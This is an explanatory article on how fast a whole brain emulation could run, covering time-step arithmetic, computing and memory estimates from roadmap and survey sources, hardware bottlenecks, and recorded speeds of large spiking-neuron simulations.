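# The speed of an emulated human mind: where it would start and how fast it could be changed

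## What is a brain emulation, and what does its speed mean?

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the behaviour of one particular brain by reproducing the internal workings that cause it. It is also called a whole brain emulation or an upload. Nobody has emulated a human brain. Forecasters are interested in emulation because it would let engineers give a machine human abilities by copying them from a brain rather than designing them.

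Calum Chace (2018) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Two Singularities* that if the first artificial general intelligence (a machine about as capable as a person in all areas) is an emulation, it "might well start out running at the same speed" as the brain it copies. Its creators can then experiment on it by varying part or all of its architecture. They can also give it extra hardware, which nobody can do for a brain inside a skull. Because computer signals travel much faster than nerve signals, Chace allows for a two-million-fold gain in speed.

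All of this is projection. Judging it requires some idea of what sets an emulation's speed, which depends on how people would build and run one.

### From a brain to a program

Emulating a brain is usually thought to require a scan, a theory of how neurons work, and a computer. Bostrom, a philosopher, and Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, describe one way it might be done in their book chapter *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Technicians preserve a brain in a glass-like state, destroy it by cutting it into very thin slices, and photograph the slices under microscopes. Software then traces every neuron and every synapse (the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another) to produce a wiring map called the connectome. Neuroscience has to supply a library of rules for how each type of neuron and synapse responds to its inputs. A powerful computer then runs the map and the rules together,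 and the resulting upload lives in a virtual world or controls a robot body.

A wiring map alone would not be enough to emulate a brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, point out that electron microscopes capture the shape of the tissue but very little of its chemistry, which determines how strong a synapse is and how easily a neuron fires. They therefore also require recordings from the living brain, to tune the model and then check it. Current work falls far short of these requirements. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, and people have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. No team has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time.

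The rules are hard too, and some are much harder than others. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum post drafted with a language model, sorts them by timescale. Researchers understand fairly well how a neuron reacts to its inputs within milliseconds, but they know much less about how synapses strengthen and weaken over hours, or how the brain rewires itself over weeks. Most models so far leave out those slower changes, and the post predicts that such a model would behave plausibly for seconds or minutes at best and never learn anything. If a model can manage ten minutes of plausible thought, running it a thousand times faster only means that it reaches that limit in 0.6 seconds.

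Many models of brain activity are not emulations. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation if its output matches the brain's because it carries out the same causal processes, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. A simulation's output also matches, but the processes that produce it may be quite different. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It can imitate the diarist's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably invent something plausible. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the brain of the person who wrote it.

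In practice, it is less clear than the definition suggests which models count as emulations. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on several scales, including wiring accuracy, variety of cell types, capacity to learn and time resolution. They reserve the term "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the original's neurons. A model can therefore have the right number of neurons without copying any particular person's brain. The existing human-scale models are of this kind. They are feasibility tests run on supercomputers, with simplified neurons and no individual's connectome. Their measured speeds are evidence about the hardware problem, but they are not speeds of an emulated mind.

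### Running the model one step at a time

A running emulation would be an enormous set of numbers that a program keeps updating. The numbers describe the voltage of each neuron, the strength of each synapse, and the signals travelling between cells at one instant. The program uses them to calculate the state of the brain after a short interval called the time step, which is often 0.1 milliseconds.

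No single processor could hold a human brain, so many thousands would each hold a share of the neurons. In each step, every processor advances its neurons by 0.1 milliseconds, records which ones fired a spike (the brief electrical pulse that neurons use to signal), and reports those spikes to the processors that hold the receiving neurons. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, all the processors have to synchronise before the next step can begin, so the slowest one holds up the rest.

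Two clocks are now in play. Wall-clock time is time in the outside world, and model time is time inside the model, which for an emulated mind would be its subjective time. Speed-up is model time divided by wall-clock time. One second of model time contains 10,000 steps of 0.1 milliseconds. If the machine completes those 10,000 steps in one wall-clock second, the speed-up is 1, or human speed, and each step has had 0.1 milliseconds for all its arithmetic and all its messages. In general,

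speed-up = (length of the time step) × (steps completed per wall-clock second).

With a time step of 0.1 milliseconds, an emulation running at a speed-up of N has 100/N microseconds to compute each step. The table gives this time for different values of N. The figures are only arithmetic and don't imply that anyone could build a machine for the lower rows.

| Speed-up | Steps per wall-clock second | Wall-clock time per step | Model time in one wall-clock hour |
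|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 10 milliseconds | 36 seconds |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.1 milliseconds | 1 hour |
| 10 | 100,000 | 10 microseconds | 10 hours |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 0.1 microseconds | about 6 weeks |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 10 nanoseconds | about 14 months |
| 1,000,000 | 10 billion | 0.1 nanoseconds | about 114 years |

Researchers who run brain simulations usually quote the real-time factor, which is the inverse of the speed-up. A real-time factor of 100 means that one second of model time took 100 seconds to compute, a speed-up of 0.01.

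Copying a brain therefore does not fix the speed at which the copy runs, because all the durations in the copy are in model time. Suppose the effect of a certain synapse fades over 5 milliseconds. In the program that is 50 steps, which could take 5 milliseconds or several hours to run, depending on the computer. If the operators halted the program after step 5,000 on Friday and resumed it on Monday, step 5,001 would come out exactly as it would have without the pause. If the first emulation does run at human speed, the reason will be the available hardware or the operators' choices. The scan will affect the speed only through the amount of detail the computer has to handle.

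The speed also depends on more than the chip's clock rate. A 3-gigahertz processor ticks 300,000 times in 0.1 milliseconds, but it completes fewer steps per second if it spends many of those ticks waiting for data from memory or for spikes from other machines, as it may. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory capacity and the bandwidth of the links between processors now limit models of mammalian brains more than raw processing power does. Doubling the clock rate of a chip that spends most of each step waiting would barely change the speed-up. Better software could increase the speed-up on the same chips, for instance by skipping synapses that are inactive in a given step.

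An emulation's speed also depends on the length of its time step, and capturing more detail can require shorter steps. The most detailed emulations on the scale in Zanichelli and colleagues' report use steps of microseconds or less to capture fast processes inside the cell. With one-microsecond steps, a second of model time takes a million steps, so the computer must finish each one in a microsecond to run at human speed. Longer steps would reduce the computation, but past some point the model would stop behaving like the brain it copies. Nobody knows yet how much detail a faithful emulation needs, so the human-speed budget of 0.1 milliseconds per step, a convention borrowed from present-day models, could turn out to be wrong.

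### What the emulation would notice

If the emulation were in a virtual world that the same computer advanced in the same steps, it could not tell how fast it was running. If the computer slowed down, a clock in the virtual room would slow exactly as much as the emulation's thoughts. Even the thought "everything seems slow today" would be a pattern of spikes over a certain number of steps, and the results of those steps are the same at any speed. This holds whether or not the emulation has experiences, a question that Bostrom and Yudkowsky leave open.

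An emulation could tell how fast it was running by watching the real world through a camera. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an upload at a speed-up of 1,000 watching somebody drop a coffee mug. One second outside is about 17 minutes for the upload, which reads the newspaper and sends a few emails before the mug lands. An emulated physicist could calculate her own speed-up by timing the fall. At a speed-up of 0.01, a day outside would last 14.4 minutes for the emulation, and live speech would arrive a hundred times faster than normal, too fast to follow.

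Speeding up an emulation increases how much thinking fits into an hour, which is different from the familiar feeling that time is dragging or flying. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that a stimulant may make an hour seem longer, but the brain's basic operations probably run at much the same rate as before. They use a prison sentence to show how far subjective time can differ from wall-clock time. At a speed-up of 1,000, a sentence of four wall-clock years would last 4,000 years for the prisoner, while a sentence of four subjective years would be over in about a day and a half. They propose that where the length of an experience matters morally, the subjective length should count.

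### Faster, better, more numerous

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that surpasses humans only in speed. The EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* page defines it as a system that can "do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster". Bostrom's simplest example is an emulation on fast hardware. In a passage reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024), he describes an emulation that runs 10,000 times faster than a human, reading a book in seconds and writing a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a speed-up of a million, an emulation does a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. These figures are about right. The passage is less accurate about a falling teacup, which it describes as descending for several hours at 10,000 times human speed. A cup takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which is about 75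 minutes of subjective time at that speed.

Sotala (2012) notes in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that a mind running only 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month on them every year.

Thinking faster is different from thinking better. Bostrom treats speed and quality as separate forms of superintelligence. A quality superintelligence could do intellectual work that no human can do in practice, as humans can do work that other animals can't. Vernor Vinge, whom Bostrom and Yudkowsky quote, doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. For that reason, he called a sped-up human mind "weak superintelligence". In a 2009 piece for Edge, Bostrom listed better architectures and learning algorithms separately from processing speed, and thought they might matter more, although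 they were harder to predict.

Running more copies of an emulation is different from running one faster. A human takes about two decades to raise and train, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky observe that a digital mind can duplicate itself in the time it takes to copy the software, and that the duplicate starts life fully adult. Each copy needs its own computing power, so the hardware limits the number of copies. Bostrom calls a system of many cooperating intellects a collective superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of his chapter, compares it with the fast kind, using the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person at ten times human speed would find the fact in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a little faster than one.

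A hundred copies at human speed and one emulation at a speed-up of 100 both produce a hundred hours of thought per wall-clock hour. They might finish a job at the same time if it splits into a hundred independent parts. But on a proof in which each line depends on the one before, the hundred copies are hardly quicker than one copy at human speed. *Superintelligence 5* notes that groups have an advantage because their members bring different knowledge and approaches, but copies of one person would at first lack that variety.

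An operator could also confuse speed with architecture by changing the timings inside the model. Suppose she edits the neurons so that they recover sooner after each spike, or so that signals cross the brain in less model time. The emulation still runs the same number of steps per second, with the same speed-up. But she has altered the brain, and it may think differently from the original or stop thinking altogether.

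Chace's prediction about the starting speed is only about speed, while varying the architecture is meant to improve thinking. His remark about extra hardware is harder to classify, because more processors could make one emulation faster, if the work divides up well enough, or run additional copies. Sotala suggests that if the added computing is mostly parallel, it might not speed a mind up at all, but could provide something like a larger working memory, with more trains of thought going at once.

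## How much computing would one human mind need at human speed?

Nobody knows how much hardware an emulation would need to run at human speed, and only hardware beyond that amount could make it run faster than a human mind. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that later work still cites for its numbers, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) put the requirement somewhere between 10^15 and 10^30 operations per second. An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers, and the usual unit for operations per second is FLOPS.

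Almost all of this spread comes from uncertainty about how much of the physics and chemistry inside each cell the program has to calculate. Uncertainty about the size of the brain explains very little of it. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and estimates of the number of synapses range from 170 trillion to about a thousand trillion.

### How much detail is enough

Emulating an old computer means copying its bits and logic, not the electric currents in its transistors. This works because small fluctuations in a current don't change which bits are set. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, and they assume that the brain has it too, so that an emulation can leave out details below some size. A turbulent fluid lacks scale separation, because its small eddies affect the large flow, and a model that leaves them out becomes inaccurate. If the brain were like that at every scale,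 emulating it would be infeasible.

There is some evidence that small details affect what a brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions. But a neuron is far larger than a molecule, and a model of individual neurons could capture that effect, so the experiment rules out only the coarsest models.

The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail. Each level from 4 to 9 tracks everything the previous level does and adds something. The table gives the eight levels for which Sandberg and Bostrom estimate the computing needed (a petabyte, PB, is 10^15 bytes).

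| Level | What the model tracks or adds | Steps per second of model time | Operations per second at human speed | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 100 | 10^15 | 0.05 PB |
| 4. Spiking network | Single neurons, their spikes, changing synapses | 1,000 | 10^18 | 8 PB |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, voltages and currents in each part of a cell | 10,000 | 10^22 | 10 PB |
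| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10,000 | 10^25 | 1,000 PB |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, gene expression | 10,000 | 10^26 | 10,000 PB |
| 8. Protein complexes | The states those complexes are in | 10,000 | 10^27 | 100,000 PB |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell they are | 1 million | 10^30 | 1 million PB |
| 10. Single molecules | Every molecule's position | 10^15 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^11 PB |

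The range of 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second covers levels 3 to 9. Each estimate multiplies the number of quantities the model tracks by the operations each one takes per step and the number of steps per second. For example, level 6 has 10^16 compartments with 100 chemicals each, or 10^18 quantities. At 1,000 operations per quantity and 10,000 steps per second, the total is 10^25 operations per second.

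Two of the entries don't follow from the roadmap's own inputs. A spiking network with 10^15 connections, ten operations per connection and 1,000 steps per second needs 10^19 operations per second, not the listed 10^18. At level 5, 10^15 compartments at 1,000 operations per millisecond need 10^21, not 10^22. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that the numbers are rough and "quite debatable", and a factor of ten is small compared with the range of the estimates. But an emulation with a tenth of the computing it needs would run at a tenth of human speed, too slow to keep up with a conversation.

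The experts at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap mostly expected an emulation to need level 4, 5 or 6. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists these levels at 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOPS, so this informal consensus spans a factor of ten million. John Fiala, who proposed the scheme of levels, thought that level 4 was the minimum needed to capture an individual brain, and that a full account of what ion channels and chemical signals contribute would probably take level 6 or deeper. Two participants thought that some elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first, with most of the emulation moving to the simpler levels 4 and 5 once people understood the basics. Sandberg and Bostrom agree that early emulations may need more detail, and therefore more computing, than later ones, because nobody will yet know what can safely be left out.

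### What a model neuron costs

The equations that neuroscientists use for single cells make these levels more concrete. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the main equations by the number of operations each takes per millisecond of simulated time.

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron needs the least computing of the neuron models in common use. It tracks one number, the cell's voltage, which rises with incoming signals and drains back towards a resting value. If the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. This takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. The Izhikevich model adds a second number that describes how the cell recovers, which lets it reproduce bursts and other firing patterns. It takes 10 to 40 operations per millisecond if run coarsely, but hundreds or thousands if it has to be accurate.

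The Hodgkin-Huxley model calculates the currents through the neuron's sodium and potassium channels. It tracks at least four numbers, reproduces the shape of a real spike, and takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond. All of these models can treat the neuron as a single point. A multi-compartment model divides it into connected pieces, each with its own channels, so that a branch of the cell can process signals locally. The computation required grows with the number of pieces. Some models have thousands, although two to five may often be enough.

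Simulating a brain atom by atom is not feasible. Atomic simulations usually cover picoseconds or nanoseconds of simulated time, or a few microseconds on the best hardware, while an ion channel can take milliseconds or longer to open. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time. They expect atomic simulations to help indirectly, by supplying parameter values for simpler models.

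Multiplying the operations per neuron by 86 billion neurons gives modest totals. At human speed, integrate-and-fire neurons would need between 3 × 10^14 and 3 × 10^15 operations per second. Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, at 1,000 operations per millisecond each, would need about 9 × 10^16, and five-compartment versions about 4 × 10^17. But these totals leave out the synapses, of which there are roughly 2,000 per neuron even by the lower count.

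### Two estimates for a whole human brain

Zanichelli and colleagues include synapses in two scenarios. The simpler one combines integrate-and-fire neurons with synapses whose effect rises and fades after each spike. The more complex one uses five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and synapses that temporarily weaken or strengthen with repeated use. Both scenarios omit long-term learning, neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole populations of neurons respond), and the brain's non-neuronal cells.

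The website for *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts a human-scale model at about 10^19 operations per second and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons) gives those figures for the simplest possible neurons. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second for the five-compartment scenario, with 98% of them for synapses. The two totals are so close that both could come from the same calculation, but more elaborate neurons might also add little, because synapses account for nearly all the operations. With 170 trillion synapses and a time step of 0.1 milliseconds, 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second is only about eight operations per synapse per step.

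Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, estimates that simulating a typical model neuron and its synapses takes 1 to 10 million operations per second and 1 to 100 kilobytes of memory. For 86 billion neurons, that comes to about 10^17 to 10^18 operations per second, at least ten times less than the website's figure.

An event-driven program could bring the requirement well below 10^19 by recalculating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this would cut the computing for a whole brain by a few orders of magnitude, even if the five-compartment neurons still had to be updated at every step. The forum post's more cautious estimate, which includes the computing needed for learning and allows for time lost to moving data, is between 3 × 10^17 and 10^18. Hodgkin-Huxley neurons are hard to run this way because they change continuously, and the reduction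 is smaller if many densely connected neurons fire at once. Few of the programs that run brain models on graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) support the method so far.

### Matching a brain without copying it

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gets much lower numbers because he asks how much computing would be enough to do what a brain can do by any method. After consulting more than 30 experts, he finds it plausible that between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second is enough. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at less than 10%.

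Carlsmith gives most weight to estimates of how much computing it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to preserve its performance. He also takes parts of the brain whose function artificial systems can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up the computing those systems need to the whole brain. A third method calculates an upper bound from the brain's energy supply, using Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. He stresses that these are rough calculations and that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

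Doing a brain's work can take much less computing than copying the brain, because a more efficient method may give the same result. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that if all you want from an old computer is the answer to a calculation, a new machine's processor can do the sum without reproducing every step the old operating system took. Similarly, a short program might do a retina's job without modelling any of its cells. *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes a comparison of this kind, between narrow AI tasks and similar neural tasks, according to which computers running at around 10^15 operations per second already exceed the brain's basic functional capacity.

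An emulation can't take such shortcuts freely, because it has to reproduce the causes of the brain's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. In practice, nobody knows what most of the brain's circuits compute, so nobody knows which shorter program could replace them. Copying a brain without understanding it therefore takes more computing. If engineers later understood a circuit well enough to replace it, they would need less computing, but the result would be less of an emulation.

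Carlsmith's 10^15 is therefore a poor guide to how fast an uploaded person would run. Carlsmith also assumes that the right software exists and that the machine has enough memory and bandwidth.

### From computing to speed

If those assumptions held, the speed of an emulation would follow from one division:

speed-up = available effective computing ÷ computing needed at human speed.

"Effective" computing means the operations that the machine actually completes while running this program, which may be far fewer than the peak its maker advertises. Consider a machine that delivers 10^18 effective operations per second:

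- If the emulation needs 10^15, the speed-up is 10^18 ÷ 10^15 = 1,000.
- If it needs 10^18, the speed-up is 1, and the emulation keeps pace with the outside world.
- If it needs 10^22, the speed-up is 0.0001. One second of thought takes 2 hours and 47 minutes, and in a year of wall-clock time the emulation lives through about 53 minutes.

All three cases use the same machine, but changing the assumed level of biological detail moves the emulation's speed from a thousand times faster than a person to ten thousand times slower. If 10^18 were the machine's peak and the program could use only a tenth of it, all three speeds would fall tenfold. The formula also assumes that adding computing power speeds up the emulation in proportion, which stops being true once communication delays dominate.

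### Memory and the links between chips

A computer can do arithmetic fast enough and still run an emulation far too slowly if the model's current state doesn't fit in its fast working memory. Carlsmith reports that Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a very large brain simulation, lacked the 10,000 terabytes he would have needed to store its synapses, so he had the computer regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. An emulation of a particular person would have to store its wiring, because the wiring would come from a scan rather than from a rule the computer could rerun.

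The amount of storage needed is as uncertain as the amount of arithmetic, but one very large estimate is a mistake. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat an upper figure of 1.12 × 10^28 bits from the roadmap, but the roadmap's inputs (10^11 neurons, 10,000 compartments per neuron and 14 bytes per compartment) multiply to 1.12 × 10^17 bits, or 14 petabytes. That is close to the 10 petabytes in the table for level 5.

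The machine must read the data in time as well as store it. Suppose the state takes up one petabyte and the program reads all of it in every 0.1-millisecond step. At human speed, the machine must then read 10^19 bytes per second. Schons estimates that a human-scale model would need about 20,000 GPUs, so each would have to read 500 terabytes per second. An H100, a GPU that Nvidia sells for AI, can read roughly 3 terabytes per second. The emulation would therefore run at about 0.006 times human speed, even though the chips could do the arithmetic at human speed. An event-driven program would run much faster because it doesn't read idle synapses, which may help more than the arithmetic it saves.

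Chips' ability to move data has grown more slowly than their processing power. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic has grown about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Memory capacity has lagged too. Between Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 and the American supercomputer El Capitan in 2024, processing power rose about 42,400-fold and memory about 540-fold.

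Researchers at Fudan University ran a human-scale simulation on about 14,000 GPUs, and Schons attributes most of its slowdown to the links. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an analysis of several types of neuron model, from point neurons to multi-compartment ones. It found that memory bandwidth and the delay on the links were the main bottlenecks for every type.

The number of synapses also limits specialised hardware. Hala Point, an event-driven machine that Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories, holds 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take 75 of these machines to hold as many neurons as a human brain, but more than 1,300 to hold as many synapses.

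### What large machines could run

El Capitan performs 1.74 × 10^18 operations per second and has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. It could hold the model on the project's website, which needs at most 3 petabytes, but that model requires 10^19 operations per second, so it would run at 0.17 times human speed at best. Under the forum post's event-driven estimate, the emulation would run somewhat faster than human speed if operations per second were the only limit. Supercomputers of this class typically cost around $600 million. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom projected when a billion dollars would buy 10^18 operations per second. Extrapolating from supercomputers gave about 2008, while extrapolating from ordinary computers gave about 2023, which proved close.

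AI companies have built larger machines. Zanichelli and colleagues use xAI's Colossus as it stood in 2024, with 100,000 H100s. Its theoretical peak is over 10^20 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and at 80 gigabytes per chip it has 8 petabytes of fast memory. Most of that peak speed comes from circuits that only multiply matrices, and the forum post argues that a brain model can't use them. Without them, an H100 performs 6.7 × 10^13 operations per second and the whole cluster 6.7 × 10^18. The table applies the speed-up formula to both cluster speeds and ignores all delays in moving data.

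| Requirement | Speed-up at peak (10^20) | Speed-up without matrix circuits (6.7 × 10^18) | Does it fit in 8 PB? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap level 4: 10^18, 8 PB | 100 | 6.7 | Barely |
| Zanichelli and colleagues: 10^19, 1–3 PB | 10 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Roadmap level 5: 10^22, 10 PB | 0.01 | 0.00067 | No |
| Roadmap level 6: 10^25, 1,000 PB | 0.00001 | 0.00000067 | No |

The same doubt about matrix circuits explains why estimates of the number of chips differ so much. Schons's 20,000 GPUs would each have to deliver 5 × 10^14 operations per second, which an H100 can't approach without those circuits. At the lower rate, the forum post's estimate for the five-compartment scenario is about 200,000 H100s. The estimate falls to between 10,000 and 40,000 if the program is event-driven, and memory rather than arithmetic then determines the number. Even that range looks optimistic, because by the post's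 own estimate the model would take up 3 to 5 petabytes, which would fill 37,500 to 62,500 chips at 80 gigabytes each.

The largest AI data centres of 2026 are bigger than Colossus was in 2024. A cluster with ten times as many of the same chips would have 80 petabytes of memory, enough for level 5 but not level 6, and would raise each speed-up in the table at most tenfold. An emulation at level 5 would still run at only a tenth of human speed with the matrix circuits and about 1/150 of human speed without them.

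## How fast do today's largest brain simulations run?

A simulation with as many neurons as a human brain ran at about 1/65 of human speed. A simulation of one square millimetre of cortex ran 22.7 times faster than real cortex. Both use very simple model neurons, and neither copies a particular person's brain.

The table lists simulations that people have actually run, with real-time factors converted to speed-ups. Point neurons have no internal shape.

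| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine | Date | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical patch | 77,169 | 300 million | Point | SpiNNaker | 2019 | 1.0 |
| Cortical patch | 77,169 | 300 million | Point | 256 ordinary processor cores | 2021 | 1.9 |
| Cortical patch | 77,169 | 300 million | Point | One graphics card | 2023 | 3.7 |
| Cortical patch | 77,169 | 300 million | Point | neuroAIx | 2023 | 20 |
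| Cortical patch | 77,169 | 300 million | Point | Four Graphcore chips | 2026 | 22.7 |
| Macaque visual cortex | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | Point | 32 GPUs | 2025 | 0.067 |
| Mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | Multi-compartment | Fugaku | 2025 | Not in the announcement |
| Random network (Jülich) | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | Point | 1,024 GPUs | 2025 | Shown only on a graph |
| Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | 14,012 GPUs | 2024 | 0.008 to 0.015 |
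| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | LineShine | 2026 | Not stated |
| Bee navigation | Up to 32 | Up to 1,024 | Point, as analogue circuits | BrainScaleS-2 prototype | 2024 | 1,000 |

### One square millimetre of cortex

Researchers compare machines by running a model that Potjans and Diesmann published in 2014. It represents the neurons under one square millimetre of the cortex's surface, using wiring statistics from rats and cats. The neurons sit in four layers and fire 3.2 times a second on average. The benchmark's usual rules require time steps of 0.1 milliseconds and a separate record for every synapse, so the speeds are fairly comparable.

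In 2018 the fastest runs were still slower than real time. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (Kurth, Senk and colleagues, 2021) lists results from that year equivalent to 0.40 times real-time speed on ordinary processors and 0.54 times on a graphics card. SpiNNaker, a machine with thousands of small ARM processors built for networks of spiking neurons, was designed for time steps of a full millisecond, and with the benchmark's shorter steps it at first ran 20 times slower than real time. It reached real time in 2019, but only after its users rearranged the synapse calculations to suit this particular model.

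Kurth and colleagues then passed human speed on ordinary hardware. They ran NEST, a general-purpose simulation program, on two computers with 128 processor cores each. Their paper reports 1.9 times human speed in its table but 1.7 in its text. One GPU program had reached 1.4 earlier that year.

The later records come from *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026), which collects the best result for each type of machine. One Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card reached 3.7 in 2023. The same year, neuroAIx, a cluster of 35 boards with chips whose circuits the user can rewire, reached 20. In October 2026, Schöfmann and colleagues reported 22.7 on four AI chips from Graphcore.

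The simulation reached this speed by spending less time waiting for memory. Delivering spikes takes the largest part of each step, because the program has to look up synapses scattered across memory, while updating the neurons takes the smallest. Each Graphcore chip has 1,472 cores with 624 kilobytes of fast memory beside each one, so lookups are quick and take the same time wherever the data is stored. Holding the benchmark's 300 million synapses requires at least four chips.

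At this speed, a step of 0.1 milliseconds takes 4.4 microseconds to compute. The test runs each covered 15 minutes of model time and would have taken about 40 seconds. That figure leaves out the time to copy the spikes off the chips, which benchmark timings normally exclude. Anyone who wanted to watch the network's activity, or talk to it, would have to add that time.

The record speed has risen about fortyfold since 2018, but by only about a tenth in the three years since 2023. Schöfmann and colleagues find that speeds on ordinary processors, GPUs and SpiNNaker have mostly followed improvements in chip manufacturing. They say modellers aspire to 100 times real time, partly because learning takes hours or days of model time. A day of model time takes 63 minutes to simulate at 22.7 times real time, and would take a little over 14 minutes at 100 times.

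These speeds are for a network with less than a millionth of the neurons in a human brain. They show how quickly current chips can compute a time step when the whole model fits on a few chips.

### From millions of neurons to hundreds of millions

Simulations of larger networks have run much more slowly. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran a model of 32 areas of macaque cortex, most of them visual, with each area on its own Nvidia V100 GPU. The model represents each area by a patch of one square millimetre, for a total of 4.13 million neurons. One second of model time took 15 seconds on average, or 0.067 times real time, with the network in a state resembling that of a lightly anaesthetised monkey at rest.

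The extra work on each GPU can't explain a drop that large. Each of the 32 cards held about 760 million synapses, two and a half times as many as the benchmark patch. If only the number of synapses per card mattered, the RTX 4090's speed would fall from 3.7 times real time to about 1.5. The V100 is an older, slower card, and neurons in the two models fire at different rates, so these differences account for some of the remaining twentyfold gap. But the macaque model also has to send spikes between 32 computers during the run, which Golosio and colleagues identify as the main bottleneck for large networks of point neurons.

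The largest of these simulations to use detailed neurons is a mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. In November 2025 the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* described it as having almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. The conference paper's title, cited by the University of Electro-Communications (2025), gives 9 million neurons. The neurons are multi-compartment models with the branching shapes of real cells. Their properties and connections come from the institute's databases of mouse neurons.

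The announcement says that Fugaku can perform more than 400 quadrillion operations per second, but it doesn't say how long the model took to simulate a second of brain activity, and that time can't be worked out from Fugaku's speed alone. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the simulation at the Allen Institute, told GeekWire that simulations on the scale of a monkey brain now looked technically feasible. He added that running a model on a supercomputer "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate".

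Golosio and colleagues also prepared for a much larger simulation on JUPITER, the new supercomputer at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany. They concluded that JUPITER could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as in the human cerebral cortex. Their paper doesn't support Tangermann's claim, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, that the team had shown that a network of this size could run on JUPITER.

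The largest network that Golosio and colleagues ran had 230.4 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, about 1% of the neurons and 3% of the synapses in the JUPITER projection. They ran it on 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer whose operators limit the size of jobs. The network is a test case with random connections and isn't meant to resemble any brain area.

The results for larger sizes come from a dry run, in which four processes on a single computer each built the share of the network they would hold in a full simulation, and the rest of the network didn't exist. This shows whether the model would fit in memory and how long it would take to build, but not how fast it would run, because no neuron fires. The JUPITER figures are extrapolated further from these results, so they are evidence about the size of a possible simulation but not about its speed.

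### Eighty-six billion neurons

The largest simulation in the table with a published speed is Fudan University's Digital Brain, which runs on 14,012 GPUs. Lu, Du and colleagues described it in 2022 in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, and a journal published their work in December 2024. The model has 86 billion neurons, 69 billion of them in the cerebellum, the densely packed structure at the back of the brain.

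One second of model time takes 65 seconds if the neurons fire about 7 times a second on average, 78.8 seconds at 15 spikes a second, and 118.8 seconds at 30. These are speed-ups of 0.015, 0.013 and 0.008. A mind would experience about 22 minutes in each real day at the highest of these speeds and 12 at the lowest. An emulation on a machine like this would slow down whenever its neurons became more active, unless the operators held it to its slowest pace all the time.

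In the Digital Brain, spikes reach about 5 trillion synapses per wall-clock second, some 240 times as many as the roughly 22 billion in the small benchmark on four Graphcore chips. But the Digital Brain uses 3,500 times as many chips and has 160,000 times as many synapses.

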